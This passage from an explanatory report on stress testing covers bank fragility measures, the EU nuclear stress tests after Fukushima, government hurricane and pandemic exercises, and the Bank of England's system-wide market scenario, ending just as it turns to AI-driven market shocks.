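| 2 points | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 3 points | −3.6 | 5.6 |

A test that used only the two-point rise would give both banks the same result. Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, proposed a simple way to tell them apart. The tester also runs a slightly milder shock and a slightly harsher one, equally far from the original, and compares their average outcome with the outcome in the middle:

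H = (milder outcome + harsher outcome) / 2 − middle outcome

Bank A: (8.0 − 3.6) / 2 − 6.4 = −4.2

Bank B: (7.2 + 5.6) / 2 − 6.4 = 0

If H is close to zero, the damage grows in proportion to the shock. If H is negative and large compared with the bank's capital, as it is for Bank A, the damage grows faster than the shock.

Taleb and colleagues tried this on 12 large US banks, using a scenario of almost no economic growth from 2012 to 2016. H was negative in most cases, and it changed which banks appeared to be in danger. The bank with the second-largest fall in capital was one of the less fragile by this measure, while another with only the seventh-largest fall ranked first or second for fragility. They argue that the measure can be useful even when the model is somewhat wrong, just as an inaccurate tape measure will still show whether a child is growing.

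H can still miss a risk if the model or the scenarios leave out its cause. If the tester values all of Bank A's bonds at market prices and ignores its depositors, H comes out slightly above zero, because each further rise in rates lowers a bond's price by a little less than the one before. The sudden jump in losses in the example comes from the depositors, so a model that omits them can't find it. Running three sizes of recession wouldn't have helped either if interest rates fell in all of them.

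### More scenarios and reverse tests

After SVB failed, Barr called for stress tests "with multiple scenarios", as quoted in CryptoSlate's *Contagion from SVB’s collapse highlights need for banking system resilience*. In his October 2023 speech he argued that a fairly small number might be enough, because there are limited kinds of bank and limited variables that drive their losses. By then the Federal Reserve had tried an exploratory market shock with higher inflation. Banks with large trading businesses mostly lost less than in the main test, but their largest trading partners were different, which revealed exposures that the main test had not. However, the exercise did not cover unrealised losses from higher interest rates, so it would have missed SVB's main problem even though its scenario was more suitable.

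The Federal Reserve has since explored high inflation combined with recession, as well as the failure of large financial firms that are not banks. The scenario used to set banks' capital requirements has changed less, and interest rates still fell in the 2026 version.

Extra scenarios are awkward to use for setting capital requirements. If the worst result counted, a bank's requirement could jump whenever a different scenario became the worst one, and banks already complain that their requirements are hard to predict. Barr would therefore keep the exploratory results out of the formula and have supervisors use them to question banks about their risks. This can work, as it did in 2018, when the test revealed that one bank was heavily exposed to a few trading partners and the bank quickly dealt with the problem after supervisors raised it. SVB, though, already had 31 unresolved criticisms from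 supervisors, and a bad exploratory result might only have added another.

The SVB review also suggested reverse stress tests, which assume that a bank fails and work back to what could cause it. In the example, the bank loses all its equity once its bonds fall 16 percent in value, which happens if rates rise from 2 to almost 4 percent. The tester can find this number without predicting the inflation of 2022, and then only has to ask whether rates could return to 4 percent. Ten-year US government bonds had paid at least that much in almost every year from the mid-1960s to 2007.

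The result of a reverse test depends on how the tester defines failure. If failing means reporting a CET1 ratio below 4.5 percent, SVB could have passed, because most of its losses didn't count toward that ratio. A tester who asked what would leave SVB unable to repay its depositors would have been much more likely to find the weakness. Reverse tests also take a lot of examiners' time because each one has to fit a particular bank, and their results are hard to compare across banks. The Federal Reserve warned that more forceful oversight in general can add to banks' burdens and hold back lending.

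Any set of scenarios will miss some risks. Taleb and colleagues accept that the possibilities are virtually unlimited and that a real crisis will hardly ever match a scenario exactly. This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to stick with one scenario. Regulators could have tested a longer slump and a rise in interest rates, both ordinary possibilities, without foreseeing a pandemic or the collapse of a particular bank.

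## The European nuclear stress tests after Fukushima

Unlike the Federal Reserve's test for banks, the stress tests that European countries ran on their nuclear plants in 2011 and 2012 had no formal threshold for failure, so no plant could fail.

The European stress tests followed the accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. Diesel generators kept the cooling pumps running, but within an hour a tsunami more than twice as high as the plant was designed to withstand had flooded most of the generators, switchgear and batteries. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat long after a reactor shuts down, so without cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted. Hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings around them.

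A plant's design basis is the set of events that its designers must show it can withstand, such as an earthquake of a given strength or a flood of a given height. A plant may have enough spare strength to survive something worse, but its designers don't have to prove it. European regulators mostly use the earthquake or flood expected once in 10,000 years. That sounds remote for one plant, but the EU had 58 nuclear sites in 2012. If each site's defences exactly matched the standard and floods at different sites were independent, the chance of at least one flood beyond the design basis in 40 years would be:

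1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^(58 × 40) = about 21 percent

A flood above the limit is likely enough to justify asking what would happen next. The chance of an accident is lower, since many such floods would exceed the limit only slightly.

Fukushima also showed that one event can defeat several defences at once. If each of two backup generators has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that both will fail. But if both generators stand on the same low ground, one flood can disable them both.

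### From the operators to foreign reviewers

EU leaders asked for the tests two weeks after the accident. An association of western European nuclear regulators drafted the specification in April. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which advises the EU and includes the European Commission, then had to agree on it. World Nuclear News' *European stress tests still to be finalised* (2011) reported that a meeting on 12 May ended without agreement, apparently because members disagreed about whether to include man-made events such as terrorist attacks. Later that month, they agreed to leave security to a separate group.

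ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012) describes the three stages of the tests. Operators had from June to October 2011 to analyse their own plants and propose improvements. National regulators then had two months to check the analyses, demand further changes and write a national report. From January to April 2012, more than 70 experts from 24 countries reviewed the reports of 17 countries: 15 EU members, Switzerland and Ukraine.

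The experts first sent the regulators more than 2,000 written questions. Experts from Austria, which has no operating nuclear power plants, asked 147, while France's asked 108 and Sweden's asked 7. In February the experts met in Luxembourg for two weeks, where each country's regulator had to present its report to three separate teams and answer their questions. In March, teams of eight spent three or four days in each country and visited a plant of their choice. Nobody could review their own country. The national regulator could comment on the draft, but the visiting team decided what went into the final version.

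These visits were too short for a full inspection. At Germany's Grafenrheinfeld plant, reviewers looked at emergency arrangements and specific equipment but did not evaluate the plant as a whole, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Review of European nuclear power plants to be continued*. Reviewers eventually visited 23 sites.

### Raising the water until something fails

The tests covered extreme natural events, the loss of power and cooling, and the management of a severe accident once fuel starts to melt.

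For floods, ENSREG asked operators to begin at the design basis and raise the water level step by step until they found a cliff edge. They then had to propose a way to avoid it. The table shows how this would work for an invented plant whose design basis is a flood of 5 metres and whose generator room has a doorway at 6 metres.

| Flood height | Power that remains | Time until the fuel overheats |
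|---|---|---|
| 5.0 metres | Grid, generators and batteries | No time limit |
| 5.5 metres | Generators and batteries | More than 72 hours |
| 5.9 metres | Generators and batteries | More than 72 hours |
| 6.1 metres | Batteries only | 2 hours |

An extra 20 centimetres of water reduces the available time from more than three days to two hours. The plant would have looked safe if the operator had tested it only at 5.9 metres. Once the operator knows about the doorway, it can raise the opening or fit a watertight door without first working out how often a 6.1-metre flood will occur. Several countries planned to raise openings like this one. Such thresholds are easier to find in a nuclear plant than in a bank, because an engineer can measure the height of a doorway but nobody can measure how much bad news will make depositors run.

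For power and cooling, operators removed one layer of protection after another, whatever the cause or likelihood of its loss. They began with the grid, then removed the backup generators, and also considered the loss of the river, sea or other place where the plant sends its waste heat. The result was a length of time. ENSREG gives these typical times after a plant has lost the grid and its backup generators, assuming that nobody takes any countermeasures:

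| Reactor or fuel store | Time until the fuel starts to overheat |
|---|---|
| Some boiling water reactors (the type at Fukushima) | 30–40 minutes |
| Large pressurised water reactor | 1–4 hours |
| Small pressurised water reactor | about 10 hours |
| Advanced gas-cooled reactor | more than 10 hours |
| Pressurised water reactor, open for refuelling | 1–3 hours |
| Storage pool holding all the fuel from a reactor | 7–9 hours until the water no longer covers the fuel |

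These times matter only relative to how long staff need to respond. A crew that needs 90 minutes to fetch and connect a mobile generator will be in time for a reactor that allows four hours but not for one that allows 40 minutes. Most plants also have pumps that don't need outside electricity, such as diesel-driven pumps, which can give a pressurised water reactor more than 72 hours. Countries differed in how cautious their assumptions were, so a shorter time doesn't always mean a weaker plant. Typical batteries had a design life of one to three hours, but tests at some plants suggested that six to nine hours was more realistic.

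Thinking through a blackout also exposed practical problems. Some valves close automatically when the power fails, which helps contain radioactive material but can block the flow of cooling water. Staff might have to open these valves by hand, but electrically locked turnstiles could stop them from getting there.

Most plans for severe accidents assumed that only one reactor on a site would fail, whereas several had failed together at Fukushima. Few countries had guidelines for an accident during a shutdown or in a fuel storage pool, and no country studied what would happen if fuel melted in a pool.

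### What the reviewers found

Countries did worst at searching for cliff edges in natural disasters. Only a few raised the flood level as ENSREG had asked. Nearly half used neither of the standard methods for finding how strong an earthquake their plants could survive, and only stated that the plants had some margin.

Many countries argued that a flood beyond the design basis was too unlikely to need analysis. The reviewers accepted this where local geography made such a flood practically impossible, but told the others to consider doing the analysis. These countries had used a low estimated probability to rule out the kind of event that had just destroyed a plant in Japan. ENSREG suggested that they may have skipped the analysis because the timetable was short and there was no agreed method. Countries that did the analysis found useful improvements.

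The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012), published that October, gave figures for the 132 reactors then operating in the EU:

- At four reactors in two countries, operators would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power, their means of removing heat, or both.
- Ten reactors had no instruments on site to measure earthquakes.
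- Four countries had extra safety systems that were fully independent of the normal ones and well protected, for example in bunkers.
- Seven countries already had mobile equipment, such as diesel generators, for emergencies.

National regulators concluded that no plant had to shut down for technical reasons, a judgement the Commission had no legal power to make itself. The Commission did report that practically all plants needed improvements and that the tests had identified hundreds of upgrades. The tests also made public that, in many cases, countries had still not carried out measures agreed after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

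The Commission estimated that the upgrades would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor and €10 billion to €25 billion in total. These figures were rough because they relied on estimates from France, which had more than a third of the EU's reactors.

Some regulators disliked how the Commission had drawn its conclusions, World Nuclear News reported in *Stress tests show room for EU improvement*. The peer reviewers had written a separate report on each country, while the Commission compared countries with one another, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Comparison puts more pressure on weak performers, but it can be unfair when countries have calculated their results differently.

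### How much the countries carried out

Each country published an action plan at the end of 2012, and experts from other countries reviewed the plans in April 2013 and April 2015. The Commission wanted countries to complete the vast majority of the improvements by 2015. In *EU-Stresstest*, an October presentation for Germany's Öko-Institut, Pistner (2015) gave 2020 as the target for completing all of them. He also noted that reviewers had recommended many of the measures only as "good practice", so not every country had to adopt them.

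Some delays had technical causes. The Swiss regulator, ENSI (2015), reported that experts at the 2015 review found it had openly explained the reasons for its own delays. France's regulator, ASN, issued its *Closure Report of the Stress Tests NAcP* (2020) eight years after its original plan. Greenpeace complained in *Lessons Not Learned From Fukushima* (2021) that some countries had not published an updated plan since 2015.

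ENSREG published reports on overall progress in 2019, 2021 and 2024. According to the European Commission's web page *Nuclear safety*, updated in 2026, ENSREG is still monitoring countries with unfinished actions but plans no more of these reports. An unfinished action could be a minor study or a major construction project, so the number of unfinished actions is a poor measure of the remaining danger. Even so, some countries have taken more than a decade over work that the Commission wanted mostly done in three years.

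### The critics and the regulators' replies

Greenpeace commissioned the most detailed early critique, *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants* (Wenisch and Becker, 2012). According to the anti-nuclear group WISE (2012), two of its main complaints were that the tests had no criteria for passing or failing and that the people who ran and checked them were not impartial.

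Operators supplied the basic analysis and had an interest in a good result. The official answer was that EU law makes operators primarily responsible for safety, and that national regulators checked their work and inspected every operating plant after Fukushima. Foreign reviewers then checked the regulators' work. This process was stronger than the 2011 European bank test, whose central reviewers had no direct access to the banks. However, national regulators nominated most of the reviewers, many of whom were also regulators. These regulators might have been lenient with colleagues who would soon review their own country. Experts from countries without nuclear plants had less reason to be lenient. ENSREG acknowledged that the reviewers saw only a snapshot of each plant and could not verify everything.

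Critics also objected to the scope. World Nuclear News' *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'* reported that national regulators could decide whether to include aircraft crashes. The separate security group discussed deliberate crashes, sabotage and cyberattacks, but it looked at practices across the EU and did not assess individual plants. Governments argued that national security was their own responsibility and that much of the information had to stay secret. The Commission added that the tests covered many of the effects of a crash, because operators had to assume a total loss of power and cooling whatever the cause. This reply is only partly convincing, because a large aircraft could also start a fuel fire or break through a building. The Commission itself accepted that the two exercises together had left questions unanswered.

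Greenpeace's *European post-Fukushima nuclear stress tests* (2015) also criticised the tests for omitting emergency plans for the area outside the plants, such as evacuation plans. The Commission responded by ordering a study of these plans. It noted that more than 100,000 people lived within 30 kilometres of each of 47 EU plants.

### Peer review instead of a pass mark

ENSREG designed the tests to examine safety margins beyond what the law required. It found no sign that any plant was breaching its licence. National regulators remained responsible for checking compliance and could act against a plant that broke its licence terms. A single pass mark would also have been hard to set because the reactors' designs differed so much.

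The Commission nevertheless came close to setting a pass mark afterwards. It recommended that every plant should have more than one hour to restore safety functions without human intervention, and should be able to withstand ground acceleration of at least 0.1 g. Four reactors missed the one-hour mark, but this had no automatic consequence. A binding pass mark would have put more pressure on the operators of those four reactors, but the operator of a plant with 70 minutes might then have stopped looking for improvements. Without a binding mark, operators could propose upgrades without admitting that their plants had failed, and every participating country identified some.

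All the national reports were published in English, so outsiders could see which countries had skipped part of the work, and reviewers from other countries could challenge the reports line by line. It is hard to tell how many of the upgrades resulted from the stress tests, because several governments had ordered their own checks before the European specification existed, and any regulator would have felt pressure to act after Fukushima. The process was also weak when a country didn't cooperate. ENSREG could only recommend that regulators "consider" asking for the missing flood analyses.

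Other countries have since used the method voluntarily, including Armenia, Belarus and Türkiye. Nuclear Engineering International's *ENSREG sees significant progress at Belarus nuclear plant* reported that Belarus had carried out 17 of ENSREG's 22 recommendations by 2021.

ENSREG warned in 2012 that the stress tests took too many people and too much time to repeat often. A 2014 EU law instead requires countries to review one another on a single safety topic at least every six years. The first of these reviews, in 2017–2018, covered the ageing of reactors, and the second, in 2023–2024, covered fire protection.

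## Hurricane and pandemic exercises that test the agencies themselves

Bank and nuclear regulators test the companies they oversee, but agencies also test themselves, usually through role-played exercises. Three large exercises came shortly before the kind of disaster they simulated: a 2004 exercise on a hurricane in New Orleans, and two on pandemics, held in the United Kingdom in 2016 and the United States in 2019. Each exposed serious weaknesses, many of which remained when the real disaster came.

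### Hurricane Pam

In the late 1990s, Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for an exercise on a catastrophic hurricane. Several storms had narrowly missed New Orleans, and FEMA knew the city could flood. FEMA agreed, but according to Van Loo it delayed the exercise, called Hurricane Pam, for more than five years and cut several proposed scenarios. In 2004, about 300 local, state and federal officials met to plan for a flood that would overwhelm the hospitals, kill many people and leave hundreds of thousands of residents stranded. Few of the most important decision-makers attended.

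Innovative Emergency Management, the contractor that wrote the scenario, came very close to predicting what Hurricane Katrina did the following year:

| | Hurricane Pam (simulated) | Hurricane Katrina (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| People left homeless | 1.1 million | 1 million |
| Rainfall | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Chemical plants flooded or shut down | 57 | more than 50 |

The contractor had also planned to ask what the authorities should do if water broke through the levees protecting the city, as it later did during Katrina. FEMA reduced the funding after the exercise had begun and dropped that question.

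FEMA kept the results private, and the final report came too late for major changes. When Katrina struck, the agency had no detailed plan for responding to a hurricane and had to work out its procedures during the crisis. It was slow to send rescue workers and supplies. It turned away truckloads of bottled water donated by Walmart and stopped the Coast Guard from delivering fuel, while firefighters who had come to help waited for days in hotels.

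Van Loo blames much of this on the five-year delay. That is fair for problems that took money or construction to fix, but a year was probably long enough to decide who could accept water deliveries.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of how the UK would cope with an influenza pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024) describes the exercise and what happened afterwards. Thirteen government departments took part, along with health agencies, six prisons and only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together each area's public services to plan for emergencies.

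The participants worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis management centre. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise report concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 lessons, including one about a plan to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed far more support to take them.

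Because the scenario started in week seven, nobody practised stopping the virus early. No UK exercise before 2020 rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, had come closer. Its scenario began with three patients with Middle East Respiratory Syndrome (MERS), a deadly coronavirus disease, and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation.

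The Department of Health never assigned these actions to anyone, and it did not finish the briefing paper or the work on quarantine. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, nobody at the department or at Public Health England, then the public health agency, looked at the two exercises together and asked how the UK might stop a new disease as contagious as Cygnus's influenza. The head of Public Health England told the inquiry that a "large scale" outbreak of such a disease had meant a few hundred cases, and that the agency had never planned to do mass testing.

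Ministers responded to Cygnus in February 2017, when a committee of the National Security Council agreed to consider keeping non-essential workers at home and other "more radical measures" against transmission, although nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took over the work, but its plan left out those measures. The committee never met again. The board did not meet for a year after November 2018, and when it met in January 2020 the coronavirus was already spreading. In June 2020, work on 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons was still incomplete.

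Many officials blamed the delay on Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepted that this caused further delay but found that the programme would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway. A senior official had warned in August 2017 that the Department of Health was not giving it enough resources. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, said he had been reassured by the existence of the board, which was set up in response to the bad exercise result, although its work was behind schedule.

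The government also kept the results from people who needed them. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation had gone to court. The association did not learn of Exercise Alice until 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

### Crimson Contagion

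The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran its own pandemic exercise, Crimson Contagion, over eight months in 2019. Participants came from 12 federal agencies, 12 states, 96 local jurisdictions, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations. In meetings and conference calls, they responded to a virus that would infect 110 million Americans. Organisers released the news in stages. When they announced early on that the country had more than 12,000 cases, participants called for social distancing and working from home.

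The draft report, dated October 2019, warned of shortages of ventilators, needles, syringes and other supplies. The government had already recognised the need for a larger stock of ventilators 13 years before the coronavirus pandemic, but its contracts to buy them had fallen through. In 2020 hospitals in some areas ran short of ventilators, beds and masks.

The exercise did not cover how the country would rapidly expand testing for the virus. Expanding testing was one of the worst problems of early 2020, when laboratories that could have run tests had to wait for federal approval. By 13 March the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had run 8,500 tests in total, whereas South Korea had been able to test 10,000 people a day since late February. After its MERS outbreak, South Korea had passed a law allowing immediate approval of tests in a health emergency.

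HHS marked the draft report "DO NOT DISTRIBUTE", and the public saw it only after someone leaked it to the press during the pandemic. Van Loo found no evidence of a final version. HHS could hardly have built up a large stock of ventilators in the three months or so between the draft and the first American cases. A faster procedure for approving diagnostic tests would have cost little and might have been ready in time, so leaving diagnostic testing out of the exercise may have done more harm than failing to act on the report.

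### Exercise Pegasus

In the autumn of 2025, the UK held its largest pandemic exercise so far, with thousands of participants from all four nations. A ministerial statement on the website Parallel Parliament (2025) describes three exercise days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, which covered the emergence of a disease, its containment, and efforts to limit the damage once it had spread. The scenario used a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The exercise corrected two faults of Cygnus by starting at the beginning of the outbreak and using a virus other than influenza.

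The UK government has published only a few early findings from the exercise. Its *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (March 2026) reports that the exercise showed a need for clearer decision-making roles and guidance, particularly for local organisations. The strategy's introduction adds that ministers should have access to a wider range of scientific advisers.

Some of the promised actions follow directly from these findings. The Cabinet Office will publish guidance on what each department must do in an emergency. Officials also tested a draft plan for respiratory diseases during Pegasus, and they will adapt it for diseases that spread in other ways, such as through insects or contaminated food. The magazine National Health Executive lists other commitments, including a draft law covering all kinds of pandemic, services for mass testing and contact tracing, and larger stocks of laboratory chemicals.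 The strategy has about £1 billion of funding for health protection in the current spending period.

It is too early to say whether the government has acted on Pegasus, because these commitments run to 2030. After Cygnus, too, officials produced a work plan and a draft law. The new strategy is hard to attribute to Pegasus, because the government had already promised it in response to the Covid-19 inquiry.

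The inquiry had recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. Live participation in Pegasus ended on 5 November 2025, according to the health minister Dalton (2025) in *Disease Control*, so a report on the first three phases would have been due in early February 2026. In January, a minister told the House of Lords that a fourth phase, on recovery, would take place that summer and that the report would follow in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Local planners therefore have to wait about a year for the full findings from the first three phases, even though the early findings mostly concern them. The government can argue that the exercise was not over until the fourth phase.

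### Four faults and four reforms

Van Loo, writing before Pegasus, finds four faults in the American exercises and proposes a remedy for each.

American agencies can choose whether to test themselves. HHS requires hospital groups that want certain federal funds to test each year how they would handle a surge of patients, but no law requires a similar test of HHS or FEMA. FEMA could therefore postpone the Hurricane Pam exercise for years, and agency heads usually leave exercises to more junior staff. Van Loo wants Congress to require regular exercises, at least every two or three years for public health, and to make agency directors take part. He would not extend this to every agency. The armed forces may already have enough reason to run demanding war games, and he doubts that an agency that prosecutes workplace discrimination could use a stress test.

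He proposes outside oversight to counter secrecy. Agencies would normally publish their results, and a body such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could supervise the exercises. Independent academics could review the scenarios beforehand. Epidemiologists already knew how important testing was, so they would probably have noticed that it was missing from Crimson Contagion. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached similar conclusions, recommending a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and a "red team" of experts from outside government to challenge the plans for it.

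Van Loo suggests that agencies make scenarios more imaginative by appointing forecasters, as the carmaker Ford has done, and having them study what went wrong in other countries. These forecasters would need senior positions, because in two cases somebody imagined the problem but lacked the power to make the agency prepare for it. Hurricane Pam's contractor had thought of the levees. At a 2014 workshop for HHS, the CDC and other agencies, participants gave a 50 percent chance to a scenario in which public health agencies badly mishandled an influenza pandemic in 2020.

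The fourth fault is that exercises rarely judge the agency's performance. FEMA and HHS deliberately left evaluation out of theirs. Van Loo wants each agency to receive frank feedback and something like a grade, along with an estimate of the deaths and economic damage its poor preparation would cause. Political leaders would then find it harder to say they had not understood the consequences.

Cygnus weakens the case for this last proposal, because its report contained a harsh verdict and the government still left most of the work unfinished. An evaluation is of little use if nobody has the responsibility and the money to fix the problems it reveals. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry addresses this more directly by recommending an action plan that names the organisation responsible for each step.

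### Harm as a result of the players' decisions

The scripts for the American exercises fixed the amount of harm in advance. In Crimson Contagion, 110 million Americans would catch the virus however well the participants responded. Van Loo argues that this hides the benefit of being prepared, and that the harm should depend on the participants' decisions.

Suppose an exercise starts with 1,000 infected people, and infections double every five days until officials have enough tests to find and isolate everyone infected. One percent of infected people die. The table shows the results for a team that has the tests ready on day 10 and one that has them ready on day 30. The last two columns show the same teams facing a virus that spreads half as fast.

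| Tests ready | Infections, doubling every 5 days | Deaths | Infections, doubling every 10 days | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 4,000 | 40 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Day 30 | 64,000 | 640 | 8,000 | 80 |

The slower team learns that its 20-day delay caused 600 deaths, which is harder to ignore than a general recommendation to improve testing. But the same delay causes only 60 deaths if the virus spreads half as fast, so an agency with a bad result could challenge the model, as banks do with the Federal Reserve's. Van Loo accepts that such estimates are uncertain and suggests publishing a range, with labels such as "worst case" and "most likely".

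A team that stops the outbreak on day 10 also never has to deal with overcrowded hospitals, so the exercise doesn't test that stage. The organisers of Cygnus made sure they tested it by starting in week seven, when the damage was already done. A good programme would probably need both kinds of exercise.

### Hindsight, cost and candour

These exercises are well known because disasters followed them. An exercise for a disaster that never happens is unlikely to lead to a public inquiry, so these cases can't show how often officials are right to set a warning aside. Van Loo acknowledges the risk of hindsight bias and says he does not mean to pass final judgement on past exercises. One safeguard is to check whether anyone raised the problem beforehand, and people had raised both of the most important omissions. Participants in Exercise Alice asked for a plan to expand testing four years before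 the pandemic, and Hurricane Pam's contractor proposed the question about the levees.

Preparing for one emergency can take time away from preparing for another. In 2019 British officials put Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for a no-deal Brexit, ahead of pandemic planning because a no-deal exit had a date and looked more urgent. The UK eventually left with a deal, but a pandemic did come. Some of the Yellowhammer work was still useful. Ministers told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could move to pandemic work, and it had also built up stocks of critical medicines. Preparations that help in many emergencies are a safer choice than a detailed plan for one.

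Rough numbers can help with the decision. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a pandemic like that of 1918 would cost the world more than $3 trillion. If the chance of one is 1 percent a year, the expected loss is $30 billion a year:

0.01 × $3 trillion = $30 billion

A measure that reduced the damage by 1 percent would then be worth about $300 million a year worldwide. A single government would receive only part of that benefit, and in most years none. Van Loo leaves the full comparison of costs and benefits to others. His strongest examples are cheap organisational changes, such as deciding in advance how to approve tests quickly.

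The hardest objection to answer is that officials who expect publication may choose an easier scenario or write a gentler report. Van Loo suspects that FEMA and HHS avoided evaluation partly because a critical report could leak. He also warns that publicity could push leaders to prepare too much to protect themselves from blame. The Cygnus report might have been less blunt if it had been due for publication within three months. The early findings from Pegasus, which the government wrote for publication, are much milder, but they are too incomplete for a fair comparison.

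Secrecy has not reliably protected candour either, since the American exercises were secret and still did not evaluate performance. It also kept useful information from British councils. Letting outsiders control the scenario and the evaluation would reduce the problem, because the agency would no longer be assessing itself. Participants might still be reluctant to admit mistakes in front of outsiders, but publishing the findings without saying who made which mistake could help.

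### What simulator training can and can't support

To show that simulations help individuals, Van Loo cites a review by Hays, Jacobs and colleagues (1992) of 26 experiments on flight simulators, and a study by Koglbauer (2016) in which pilots who had trained in a simulator performed better in critical flight situations. Borg Sapiano and colleagues (2018) found that student nurses did better on tests after practising on virtual patients than before. There is also some evidence that simulations help teams such as firefighting units and air traffic control towers.

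Government departments have a harder time learning from exercises than pilots do. A pilot can practise the same emergency many times, sees at once what went wrong, and will be at the controls in a real one. A national exercise takes place every few years, and many participants have changed jobs by the time of the real event. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists this loss of institutional memory among the causes of inaction. Pilots can also correct their own technique, but an official who discovers a shortage of ventilators needs somebody else to pay for more.

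Practice can also make people overconfident. Van Loo cites war-game experiments by Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2006) in which participants could come to overestimate their chances of winning future conflicts.

The simulator studies therefore support frequent, small drills with a measurable result more than a large national exercise every three years. LampLighter (2026) shared a recent example from Ars Technica in *Patient-zero Drill Put Health Facilities to the Test*. Actors with make-up and fake symptoms went into 73 health facilities as if they were the first patients in an outbreak, and 40 percent of the facilities failed. Managers can repeat a drill like this after retraining staff to see whether the failure rate falls. But it tests only the first steps at each facility and can't show whether a government would find enough tests or hospital beds for the thousands of patients who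 might follow.

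## System-wide market tests and AI trading agents

The Federal Reserve calculates each bank's losses separately, using a price path it sets in advance. In a real crisis, firms' reactions move those prices. In 2023 the Bank of England began a test designed to include these reactions, and in January 2026 a committee of MPs asked the Bank to test for market shocks caused by AI as well.

### How a sensible sale spreads

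Suppose three funds each own the same bonds, worth 100 and bought mostly with borrowed money. Their lenders require each fund's loan to stay below 90 percent of the value of its bonds. Fund A owes 87, Fund B 85 and Fund C 83. Bad news then lowers the value of each fund's bonds to 96.

If a regulator tests each fund separately, only Fund A is in trouble. Its loan is now 90.6 percent of the value of its bonds, while Fund B's is 88.5 percent and Fund C's is 86.5 percent. Fund A does the sensible thing and sells bonds to repay part of its loan. But suppose that each fund's sale lowers the price by another 2, and that each fund sells enough to avoid having to sell again:

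| Event | Price of the bonds | Next fund over its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 96 | A (87 / 96 = 90.6%) |
| Fund A sells | 94 | B (85 / 94 = 90.4%) |
| Fund B sells | 92 | C (83 / 92 = 90.2%) |
| Fund C sells | 90 | None |

Of the total fall of 10, the news caused 4 and the funds' reactions caused 6. Funds B and C had to sell even though each had passed its own test. *The SWES* (Foulger, 2024), a Bank of England speech, describes the same problem in real markets, where behaviour that is rational for each firm can together create a risk for all of them.

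If a buyer had stepped in after Fund A's sale and kept the price at 95, both of the other funds would have been saved. How far a shock spreads therefore depends on who is willing to buy and how quickly, which a regulator can't learn from the sellers' accounts.

### The first system-wide test

Two recent episodes worried the Bank of England. In March 2020, investors around the world rushed to sell assets for cash. In the autumn of 2022, a jump in interest rates hit liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which pension schemes use to hold more government bonds than they could buy with their own money. LDI funds and pension schemes sold about £38 billion of UK government bonds (gilts) in three weeks.

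The Bank of England launched its first system-wide exploratory scenario in June 2023. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and collect collateral from both. The Bank estimates that these firms accounted for more than 60 percent of trading in gilts and managed over 90 percent of the liability-driven investment (LDI) market (Bank of England, 2024). Because the test was exploratory, no firm could fail it.

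The scenario lasted ten working days. In it, a sudden geopolitical crisis raised gilt yields by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in 2022. The extra interest that investors demand on corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, about as much as in 2020. A medium-sized hedge fund defaulted, and sovereign wealth funds announced that they would hold less government debt.

In the first round, the Bank gave the firms daily paths for about 40 market prices and asked what they would do and why. It added up the answers, scaled them to cover firms that had not taken part, and checked whether the firms' plans were compatible. In the second round, it told firms where their expectations looked wrong and made the scenario worse to reflect their combined reactions. In this harsher scenario, the extra interest on corporate bonds rose further and short-term loans became harder to get. The firms then reconsidered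 their decisions.

The non-bank firms faced about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for cash or collateral to cover losses on borrowed or derivative positions. They met most of their needs by pledging bonds they already owned, without having to sell. This was partly because regulators had told LDI funds to keep larger reserves after the events of 2022.

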